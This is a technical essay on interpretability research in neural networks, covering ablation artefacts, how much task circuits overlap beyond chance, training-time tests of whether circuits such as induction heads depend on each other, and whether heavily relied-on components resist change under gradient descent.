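Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation may put a network in a state that no input could produce. Later components were not trained on such states, so they may behave erratically.

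Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how far from normal an ablation can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.25 on a true statement and 2.75 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which statement the model is reading, so it counts as a dose of 0. The false statement is at −1, but setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of −12. The experiment would then measure the effect of an extremely strong "false" signal instead of a missing one. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over many statements is closer to neutral overall, but can still be far off for a particular pair.

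Removing more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit with their outputs on a sentence containing three different names. This lowered the margin by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. More than a fifth of the damage from ablating the circuit therefore came from the other 118 heads pushing the model towards the wrong name.

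Some of that may be real dependence, since those heads may need the circuit's output to work properly. But they were also receiving contradictory information, some from the original sentence and some from the substitute, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". Spoofing adds to the measured loss while self-repair subtracts from it, and both can happen in the same ablation. The loss from removing a component can therefore overstate or understate how much depends on it.

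## How many tasks rely on the same parts?

Dependency breadth can be measured by counting tasks instead of components. Researchers find a circuit for each of several tasks, check how much the circuits overlap, and remove the shared components to see which tasks the network performs worse on. If removing a head harms performance on five of the tasks tested, the head's breadth is five. The removal step is essential because overlap alone shows only that the search picked the same component for more than one task.

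### Overlap and chance

Most studies measure the overlap between two circuits in one of two ways. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, divides the number of components the circuits share by the number in at least one of them. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared components by the number in the smaller circuit, so it equals 1 when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

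Both measures, intersection over minimum and the Jaccard index, rise with circuit size, even for unrelated circuits. Suppose a model has 100 heads and two circuits each contain 50 of them, picked at random. Each head in one circuit has a one-in-two chance of being in the other, so the circuits share 25 heads on average. With 25 shared heads, the intersection over minimum is 25/50 = 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 25/75 ≈ 0.33. For randomly picked circuits that contain fractions *p* and *q* of all components, the expected intersection over minimum is the larger of *p* and *q*, and the expected Jaccard index is about *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

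| Share of the model in each circuit | Share of each circuit in common by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.67 |

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter model on ten string operations and found a circuit of neuron activations for each. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols shared 62% of the smaller circuit, and those for appending and prepending one string to another shared 61%. The reverse and swap circuits each contained 16% of the model's activations, while the append and prepend circuits contained 34% and 39%. Because larger circuits overlap more by chance, the expected overlap was 16% for reverse and swap and 39% for append and prepend. The overlap between reverse and swap was therefore much further above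 chance.

This calculation still underestimates the overlap expected by chance, because circuits aren't spread evenly through a network. In the last four layers of the model's decoder, the copy circuit kept 17–42% of the activations in the attention part that takes information from the input string, but at most 3% of the rest. Two circuits concentrated in that part will share more than the formula predicts. As with ablation controls, the random circuits should match the real ones in each layer and each type of component.

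### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the indirect-object task and for Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both. Four of the others were only in the indirect-object circuit, and the remaining three, which gather information about the object in question, were only in the Colored Objects circuit. Random circuits of these sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads.

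Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads did the same job. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right. It always named one of the three colours, but its inhibition heads, which should have steered it away from the wrong ones, spread their attention over all three. The researchers forced four heads to attend only to the two wrong colours: three inhibition heads and one head that directly suppresses whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, then paid less attention to the wrong colours, responding to inhibition just as they do in the indirect-object circuit. This is better evidence than the rise in accuracy, which isn't surprising because the researchers needed to know the right answer to aim the heads at the wrong ones.

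Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped much less with the indirect-object circuit. The circuit for giving a plausible end year for a war shared only 3 of its 18 components with it, and the circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16.

The original two tasks also shared fewer of their most important heads in larger models. Their top-ten lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the top ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role, copying or suppressing a word, on Colored Objects. They ranked outside the top ten for that task, so comparing only the top-ranked heads would miss them.

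### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani tested more tasks and focused more on removal. Their main experiments covered six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science exam questions, and hard science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

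The researchers then removed each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. The table also compares removing a task's own circuit with removing a random set of the same size. EAP-IG and RelP both estimate effects from gradients.

| Units | Method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Extra harm compared with random removal (share of intact accuracy) |
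|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 56% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 11% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 50% |

When circuits were made up of whole heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as removing its own. The RelP average combines a gap of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with gaps within about a point of zero in the other three.

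In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG result was almost inevitable. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit of about 24 components included 22 of them. Two such circuits must share at least 18 MLP blocks, and random circuits with the same make-up would have a Jaccard index of about 0.63. The measured indexes in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Removing 22 of the 26 MLP blocks would probably leave the model unable to do most tasks, regardless of which task the circuit came from.

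The large share of MLP blocks also undermines the comparison with random sets. Li and Subramani drew each random set from outside the circuit and aimed to match the circuit's mix of heads and MLP blocks, but only about four MLP blocks were left to draw from. Some of the extra harm from removing the circuit may therefore come from removing more MLP blocks than the random set contained. RelP circuits in the same model contained at most about 11 MLP blocks, and their extra harm was 11%, compared with 47% for EAP-IG circuits.

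The overlap in Llama-3.2-3B is harder to explain by chance. Its six EAP-IG circuits each contained between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If the blocks had been chosen at random, about three would have been in all six circuits, but 14 were, along with three attention heads. One of these heads looked inactive, attending mostly to the start of the text. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition or the names in the indirect-object task.

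Li and Subramani also separated the components that two circuits shared from those in only one, using a stricter definition that required a component to be selected in every example. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing components found in only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But when the components found only in the addition circuit were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% of theirs. This suggests that addition had a largely separate part even at this coarse level.

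Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they describe less of what the model does. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. The circuits also partly overlapped. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit shared an average of 25 neurons with each of the other circuits, compared with about nine expected by chance. In that model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had almost the same specificity gap as neuron circuits.

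### Parts that can be separated or combined

Mondorf and colleagues tested their string circuits in the opposite way, keeping one circuit and mean-ablating everything else. The repeat circuit, which writes a string twice, could also copy a string once with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat a string at all. One would expect this if repeating uses the copying machinery and adds something to it.

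They also merged the repeat and reverse circuits. Separately, the two circuits scored 6% and 0% on the "echo" operation, which writes a string and then its last symbol again, but the merged circuit scored 78%. This suggests that parts of the network can combine to do something new. But the merged circuit was also a larger piece of a model that could already echo perfectly, and merging reduced accuracy at reversing from 96% to 10%. Adding as many random activations to the repeat circuit as the merge added would show how much of the gain came from size.

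Overlap between these circuits poorly predicted what they could do. The reverse circuit shared much with the swap circuit but swapped correctly only 1% of the time.

Another way to look for separable parts is to give a model the same problem in two languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, recorded how often each head in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M contributed strongly to its computations. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the indirect-object task, and 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task about verb tense. The second correlation is a useful baseline for the first because it includes the effect of heads the model uses for almost everything. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many heads shared by the two English tasks were also active on the Chinese one.

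They then studied the past tense in another model, Qwen2-0.5B. English usually adds an ending to the verb ("walk" becomes "walked"), while Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. A head that copies the verb was often active in both languages, but a past-tense head was often active only in English. MLP layers also helped to add the English ending. Damage to the copying head should therefore affect both languages, while damage to the past-tense head should mainly affect English.

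*Weight Patching* (2026) found a similar mixture in six instruction-following tasks. Restoring the 2,000 neurons most important for one task usually helped that task most, but it also partly restored performance on other tasks.

### One operation or general machinery?

Tasks may overlap heavily because they reuse one operation, as when GPT-2 Medium's mover heads copy a name in one task and a colour in another. They may also share components that every computation needs, such as those that convert tokens into a form later layers can use. Merullo and colleagues' evidence favours the first explanation, because the overlap was much lower for dissimilar tasks and the mover heads responded to the intervention as expected. Li and Subramani's results are better explained by general-purpose components, since addition and science questions share no obvious operation that would require 14 MLP blocks.

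Either way, the shared components have high breadth. A head may also do several unrelated jobs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models had to track each factor separately and stored information about each in its own directions of the residual stream, but single heads often contributed to several factors.

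This can happen because the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, and the task determines only the total. Suppose two heads attend to an earlier token with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the model needs a total contribution of 0.5 to factor X and 0.2 to factor Y. The first head could write only to Y at a strength of 0.5, and the second only to X at 0.83. Alternatively, both heads could write to X at 0.5, with the first also writing to Y at 0.5. Both arrangements give the same totals, but in the second, removing the first head harms both factors even though they are unrelated.

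The same head can also respond to different information when only the task changes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three numbered facts and asked whether a particular one was true. They added a vector to Gemma-2-9B's early activations, which made it answer about fact 2 when the written instruction asked about fact 1. Fact 2's share of the response in two later heads rose by 79 and 97 percentage points. The heads' influence on later components also shifted towards the pattern seen when the instruction asked about fact 2.

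These heads changed function if it is described narrowly, from "respond to fact 1" to "respond to fact 2", but not if it is described broadly as "respond to the requested fact". The answer also didn't depend much on either head, since restoring one to its original output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect.

Under generative entrenchment, what should resist change depends on whether a head does one job or several. If many tasks need the same operation from the head, changing that operation would harm them all. If the head does several separate jobs, further training might change one and leave the others alone, even though removing the whole head would harm every task that relies on it.

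### Finer units and better controls

One solution is to measure breadth for directions inside a head instead of for whole heads. *Beyond Components* splits heads and MLPs into perpendicular directions and finds independent computations within a single head or MLP. The study of hidden factors multiplies each head's attention by what it writes in a given direction and adds up the results over all heads. In the example above, this gives 0.5 for X and 0.2 for Y, no matter how the work is split among the heads. The right units may also span several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into learned subcomponents, and most of those for queries and keys had some weight in every head of their layer. This is only weak evidence that they compute across heads, because a small weight may have little effect.

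Finer units also make it easier to mistake one mechanism for several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits' connections differed between common and rare words, but they also differed between repeated searches on words of similar frequency. Connections found only for one frequency range generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so they can detect separate mechanisms.

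Overlap between tasks therefore needs an upper reference point as well as a chance level. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) provides one for a particular type of head: 73% of these heads stayed the same when the style of prompt changed but the task did not. The choice of search method can matter even more. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task that had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

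Interventions could then distinguish the explanations for a shared component, because each predicts a different result:

| What the component does | Removing all of it | Removing one direction inside it |
|---|---|---|
| One operation that several tasks use | Harms tasks that need the operation and spares others | Harms those tasks together |
| Something every computation needs | Harms nearly every task, including predicting ordinary text | Harms nearly every task |
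| Several unrelated jobs | Harms several unrelated tasks | Harms some of those tasks and spares others |

The removals would have to be small enough to leave the model working, unlike removing 22 of 26 MLP blocks. The tasks also need to differ. Li and Subramani's circuits for easy and hard science questions overlapped heavily, with Jaccard indexes of 0.76–0.96 under EAP-IG and RelP when the units were heads and MLP blocks. Counting these as two tasks would add two to the breadth of any component in both circuits, even though the model may be using it in only one way.

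## Do some circuits have to form before others can?

Ablating parts of a trained network can't show whether one part needed another in order to form. The order in which circuits appear during training doesn't show this either. If circuit A always appears before circuit B, B may build on A, or A may be easier to learn.

Ablating part of a trained model can suggest that another part needed it in order to form, even when it probably didn't. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M predicts common German trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens. In the finished model, these predictions relied on a single neuron that responds to German text. Setting it to its average value on English text more than doubled the loss. But the model had learned the trigrams early in training, when the same ablation made almost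 no difference. The neuron could already detect German by then, and the trigram predictions came to depend on it only gradually afterwards.

The researchers picked trigrams for which the neuron mattered in the finished model, so the size of the final effect isn't typical. The early independence is also less certain than it looks. Early in training, the model briefly had many other neurons that detected German, and the researchers removed neurons one at a time, so the remaining ones could have compensated.

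### Prerequisites and accelerators

To test whether circuit B depends on circuit A, researchers can block A during training, delay it or supply it ready-made, and then watch what happens to B. A is a prerequisite if B can't form without it, and an accelerator if B can form without it but forms sooner with it.

| Relation of A to B | Block A throughout | Delay A | Supply A from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
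| Prerequisite | B doesn't form | B waits for A | B may form earlier |
| Accelerator | B forms late | B forms late, possibly before A | B forms earlier |
| None (A is just easier to learn) | B forms on time | B forms on time, possibly before A | B forms on time |

Training runs are finite, so "B doesn't form" only means that B didn't form in the steps available. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits each. People doing written addition start with the units and carry to the left, but the models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and worked down to the units, even when the training data gave the answers backwards.

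To test whether models must learn the higher digits before the lower ones, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then performed at chance on the other three digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. When the answers were in the usual order, randomising the hundreds digit only delayed learning. The model learned the tens digit after about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000, and the units digit after about 200,000 instead of 40,000. Anyone who had stopped training at 100,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn these two digits without first learning the hundreds digit.

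The main problem with such experiments is that blocking A also affects the rest of the network. All the weights share one training signal, so random answers for one digit add noise to the updates for everything else. Blocking a part can also free capacity for other uses or take away capacity that B needed.

Zhao and colleagues ran two controls for the noise. First, they kept the correct answers but gave the model no training signal for the thousands digit, and the error on each lower digit still stayed near 90%, which is chance. Second, they randomised the units digit, and the model learned all the higher digits without difficulty, so a corrupted digit doesn't ruin training by itself. Removing the signal for the hundreds digit was a less clean test, because it kept the tens and units digits near chance but also left substantial errors on the thousands digit, which still had a training signal.

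Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the higher digits reveal carries. Suppose a column adds two random digits, with no carry coming in. Knowing that one of them is 9 doesn't help predict the result, because the other could be anything. But if we also know that the column produces no carry, the other digit must be 0 and the result must be 9. A model that has learned about carries from the higher digits can therefore find previously hidden patterns in the lower digits. The timing fits this explanation, since the loss fell sharply when the model's predictions began to match each of these patterns. But they didn't locate the model's internal representation of a carry, so their evidence is about dependence between skills, not between known components.

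The units digit is also hard to learn for other reasons. With two other common ways of encoding token positions, models failed to learn it in more than 2 million steps, even with nothing corrupted. The failure to learn the tens and hundreds digits is therefore better evidence that the thousands digit is a prerequisite.

In arithmetic, higher digits depend on lower ones through carries, but this dependence was reversed during training. Inferring the order of development from a diagram of the steps in a correct calculation would therefore have been wrong.

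### Supplying parts of the induction circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed training-time experiments on a known circuit. The experiments used transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer, and no MLPs. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give the label of the matching image. It first learned to choose between the two labels at random, stayed at 50% accuracy for a while, and then improved abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

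Singh and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the circuit were delaying the rest. They used a method they call clamping, which fixes chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the remaining weights learn as usual. For example, they could make a head attend perfectly to the previous token from the first training step.

The motivation for the method was a toy model in which three vectors have to multiply to a target. Three single numbers behave the same way. Suppose training adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* to make their product equal 1, by minimising ½(1 − *abc*)². The gradient for *a* is −(1 − *abc*)*bc*. If all three start at 0.1, its size is about 0.01, so *a* hardly moves until *b* and *c* have grown, and the same holds for *b* and *c*. Fixing *b* and *c* at 1 makes the initial gradient for *a* about 90 times as large, and *a* then approaches 1 smoothly.

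The induction circuit behaved similarly. Its three parts, which took the place of the three numbers, were copying previous tokens in the first layer, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output.

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | Abrupt improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Yes, after a long plateau |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Most of the circuit | Yes, much as before |
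| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and label copying | Yes, but in about 38% of the time |
| Label copying | The first layer and matching | Yes, but in about 25% of the time |
| The first layer and label copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer and matching | Label copying | No, smooth from the start |

In these results, each part of the circuit held back the others, because none of them was much use until the rest worked. This doesn't fit a simple sequence in which previous-token heads form first and induction heads follow. Copying the label also mattered more than researchers had assumed. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed the whole circuit by making copying harder to learn, and increasing the number of image classes delayed it by making matching harder.

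When Singh and colleagues made the induction head's attention perfect at each saved checkpoint of an ordinary run, label copying seemed to appear abruptly. But when they supplied the same attention throughout training, the model learned to copy smoothly. A checkpoint contains only what the model had learned under its original training signal, so editing it can't show how fast a part would have formed with the others in place.

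Supplying a part can also give misleading results. Singh and colleagues first tried giving the model the trained first-layer weights of another network. Learning was much faster when that network had the same random starting point as the model than when it had a different one. The second layer has to read from the directions in which the first layer writes, and these vary between runs. A part taken from a network with a different starting point may therefore look less important than it is. When the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning slowed severely. They suspect that some of those heads normally help with label copying, in which case the intervention took capacity away from copying.

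The model did not need any particular induction head to learn the task. Singh and colleagues trained it with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, and repeated this for each head. Each head learned the task alone, but later than all eight did together. Having all eight also made the trained model less dependent on any one of them. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect.

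The connections between the layers were similarly redundant. When the three previous-token heads (1, 2 and 5) were removed one at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much. The researchers then left one head active in each layer, while keeping the information that the second-layer head would copy. Head 2 could support three induction heads, head 5 could support two and head 1 could support one. Blocking a single previous-token head during training would therefore be a poor test of whether induction heads need previous-token information, because another head could take its place.

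In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) gave models different numbers of finished circuit parts and measured how long they took to learn the rest. The models had to determine whether a set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A model that already had two parts of a five-part circuit took 1.19–1.37 times as long to finish as one learning a three-part circuit from scratch. The time therefore depended mainly on the number of missing parts, which was three in both cases, and much less on the size of the circuit. But a partial circuit doesn't help with this task, because knowing all but one of the bits is no help in guessing the answer. Parts of real circuits are often useful by themselves, and Dong expects such parts to form earlier.

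### Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) tested a larger dependency in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for instance by attending from a noun to the adjective that describes it. In ordinary training, this specialisation appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

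To find out whether the attention pattern led to the improvement, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. For each pair of linked words, the penalty uses the largest attention weight in any head, so moving the pattern to another head doesn't lower the penalty. The table shows averages over three runs per treatment. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

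| Treatment | Prediction loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Prediction loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Lasting suppression of the attention pattern lowered the grammar score. Worse overall prediction doesn't fully explain the drop, because promoting the pattern raised the prediction loss even more without lowering the grammar score. But the suppressed models still scored above chance, so the pattern is at most a prerequisite for part of grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues say the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but they acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of that ability in other ways.

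The timing is stronger evidence that the improvement in grammar depends on the attention pattern. The researchers made the pattern appear earlier or later by changing when they applied the penalty, and grammar consistently improved after it appeared. If the pattern came first only because it was easier to learn, delaying it should sometimes have let grammar improve first.

Even so, Chen and colleagues accept that grammatical ability may depend on a structure strongly associated with the pattern they targeted, rather than on the pattern itself. Grammatically linked words are often near each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models attended less to nearby words and seemed to rely more on distant context.

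Comparing finished models would not have revealed the connection between the attention pattern and grammar. Across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, those with more of the pattern were no better at grammar, possibly because a model needs only a certain amount of it. When the researchers promoted the pattern, grammar began to improve before the pattern had finished developing.

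After a brief suppression of 3,000 steps, the attention pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the model performed slightly better at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the pattern, and after long enough suppression it no longer appeared abruptly. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, when the model was partway through learning its alternative strategy.

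If an experiment delays circuit A, the network keeps learning in the meantime and may no longer be able to form A when the researchers allow it. Dong found an extreme case in Pythia models. After enough training on plain text, the models never learned a repetition task that they could have learned earlier. Resetting only the query and key weights restored this ability in all six attempts, while resetting the value weights failed in all six. The attention heads seem to have settled into other uses. So if circuit B fails to form after a long delay to A, it may be because the heads B needed are already in use for something else, rather than because B depended on A.

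### Do other abilities need induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that the abrupt formation of induction heads leads to a much wider range of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Two studies have tested this by changing the training signal in opposite ways.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sequence contributed to a particular head's behaviour, then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters without the most influential ones. Removing up to 10% of the sequences delayed the formation of induction heads and previous-token heads, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing the same number of random sequences had little effect, so the delay wasn't caused by having less data. Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

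The induction heads still formed eventually, and reached about the same strength in every condition. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training sequences during the critical period. The influential sequences therefore speed up the heads' formation, but ordinary text is enough to produce them. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that they can't tell whether a sequence acted on the induction heads directly or by first strengthening the previous-token heads that feed them.

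They also found that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and took this as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' proposal. But they measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was late in a text than near its start, and a model can lower its loss late in a text just by copying repeated phrases.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated copying from other in-context learning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on every token that completed a repeated pair, so training did not reward predicting those tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal and reduced accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences by 66% relative to ordinary training. For a control model, they ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the repeated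 random sequences was 93.5% for the control, 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model not rewarded for copying.

The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming the capital of Egypt after five examples with other countries. The model trained without the copying signal averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers came from repeating an answer in the examples. When the researchers removed examples that contained the right answer, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1%, while the other model scored 22.1%. On this version of the tasks, both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

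This kind of learning therefore doesn't require strong induction heads to form abruptly. It could still require weak ones, because the treatment left some in place. Induction heads could also speed up this learning without being required for it. Removing the reward for copying leaves more of the training signal for everything else, which might have made up for any help the lost heads would have given. The random-token control doesn't rule this out, because it matches how much signal the model lost but not what the remaining signal rewarded.

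### Early structures that training discards

A part that forms early may not last. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons in Pythia-70M that were good at distinguishing German from English at some point in training. Most gained this ability during the same early burst of learning, and most lost it soon afterwards. However, the neuron that the German trigrams later came to depend on kept improving, and the trigrams survived.

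Most of the 229 neurons could be removed individually without noticeably affecting loss at any checkpoint tested. They may have been by-products of early learning that the network never used, or other neurons may have compensated when one was removed. Quirke and colleagues didn't prevent the neurons from forming, so we don't know whether anything else needed them in order to form.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test on the image classifier ResNet-50 in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. A class-selective neuron responds much more to one category of image than to the others. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell over the next few passes. Removing the most selective neurons from the finished network did less damage than removing random ones, which makes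 the selective neurons look unimportant.

The researchers then added a penalty on selectivity in those layers. When the penalty applied from the start, the network ended up significantly less accurate. When it began after five passes, the final accuracy was about the same as without it. Selective neurons therefore seem to help the network develop and then become mostly unnecessary. The researchers suggest that these neurons give later layers a crude solution to use until the network learns a better one, but they don't know how this improves the final result.

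The early penalty may also do harm because networks are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance early in training. Ranadive and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect labels at that stage did permanent damage. Penalizing some unrelated property over the same period would help to separate the two explanations.

If selective neurons do act as a scaffold, the network's development depends strongly on them, but their resistance to change doesn't last. Once the rest of the network can work without them, losing them does little harm, so Wimsatt's argument no longer gives a reason to expect them to persist.

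## What would show that parts others rely on resist later change?

Wimsatt argues that entrenched parts change slowly because a random change to a part with many dependents rarely leaves all of them working. If each dependent independently has a 0.9 chance of still working after the change, the chance that all do is 0.35 for ten dependents and 0.005 for fifty.

The calculation assumes that (1) changes are arbitrary, as Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge, (2) the dependents stay the same while the part changes, and (3) a dependent's failure continues to harm the system. The simulations of gene circuits were built on the same assumptions. Gradient descent violates the first two, and whether the third holds depends on the training data.

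### Gradient steps are not random

For each weight, gradient descent calculates how a small change would affect the loss. The result already includes the effects on every part that depends on that weight, because the calculation sums the contributions of all paths from the weight to the output.

Let *g* be the slope of the loss with respect to a single weight, and let *h* be the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. A downhill step of size *s* changes the loss by about −*gs* + ½*hs*², so it helps as long as *s* is less than 2*g*/*h*. With a slope of 1, a step of 0.05 helps if the curvature is 1 but does harm if the curvature is 100, where the limit is 0.02. A random mutation also goes uphill half the time, whereas gradient descent goes downhill, at least on average. A small enough gradient step therefore lowers the loss however many dependents the weight has.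 If dependents raise the curvature, they reduce the largest step that helps, but they don't make improvement unlikely.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the two kinds of search by training Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on four tasks in sequence. One method was an evolution strategy, which at each step makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to all their weights, scores the copies on the task, and moves the model towards the noise that scored well. The other was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. The two reached similar accuracy, but the evolution strategy moved the weights 94 times as far.

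Nearly all of that distance was a random walk through directions that hardly affected the tasks. For such a walk, Hoy and colleagues predict a distance of √(α²*dT*/*N*), where α is the step size, *d* the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of copies. With α = 0.00075 and 400 steps, the formula gives about 173, the distance they measured.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy, while it rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found more forgetting under the evolution strategy, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. An older ability kept declining after the new task had stopped improving, and ended about 10%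 below its best. Under GRPO it stayed stable.

When Hoy and colleagues moved the model equal distances in the GRPO direction and in a random direction, the GRPO direction damaged other abilities faster. GRPO did less harm overall because it moved the model very little, so the result doesn't show that gradient steps are gentle. Neither study compared components that have many dependents with components that have few, so the results bear on the assumption that changes are random but don't test the prediction that entrenched parts resist them.

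At least one other idea from evolutionary biology has failed to carry over to neural networks. In models of evolution, a population copes better with alternating environments when many genotypes produce the same trait. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, tested the equivalent in small networks trained alternately on two yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Over 9,720 runs, the share of inputs on which the functions disagreed explained about 50% of the variation in forgetting, the learning rate 22% and the time between switches 13%. The number of weight settings that produce the right function explained 0.03%. Skriloff suggests this is because a population can spread over many equivalent settings, while a single training run occupies only one at a time.

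### Dependents that change at the same time

The second assumption fails because gradient descent updates a part and its dependents together. A linear network with two layers illustrates what this allows. The upstream layer W₁ turns the input into an internal code, and the downstream layer W₂ has one row of weights for each dependent that uses the code. For any invertible matrix R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

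because R⁻¹R cancels. The upstream layer can therefore change its code completely, and the network's output will stay exactly the same if every dependent makes the matching correction.

For example, suppose the code for some input is (3, 1) and a dependent adds twice the first number to the second, which gives 7. Rotating the code by 90 degrees turns it into (−1, 3). If the dependent's weights rotate too, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), it still outputs 1 + 6 = 7, but with its old weights it outputs −2 + 3 = 1. The code and weights can rotate gradually together, with the same output at every angle. This works as well with fifty dependents as with one, because they all need the same R⁻¹, but changing the code without changing the dependents would break all fifty.

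*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every optimal solution for networks of this kind and shows that almost any internal code can support the same function. In one example, the researchers chose a solution in which the codes for a set of items traced the outline of an elephant. But networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom, and their codes have to reflect the structure of the task.

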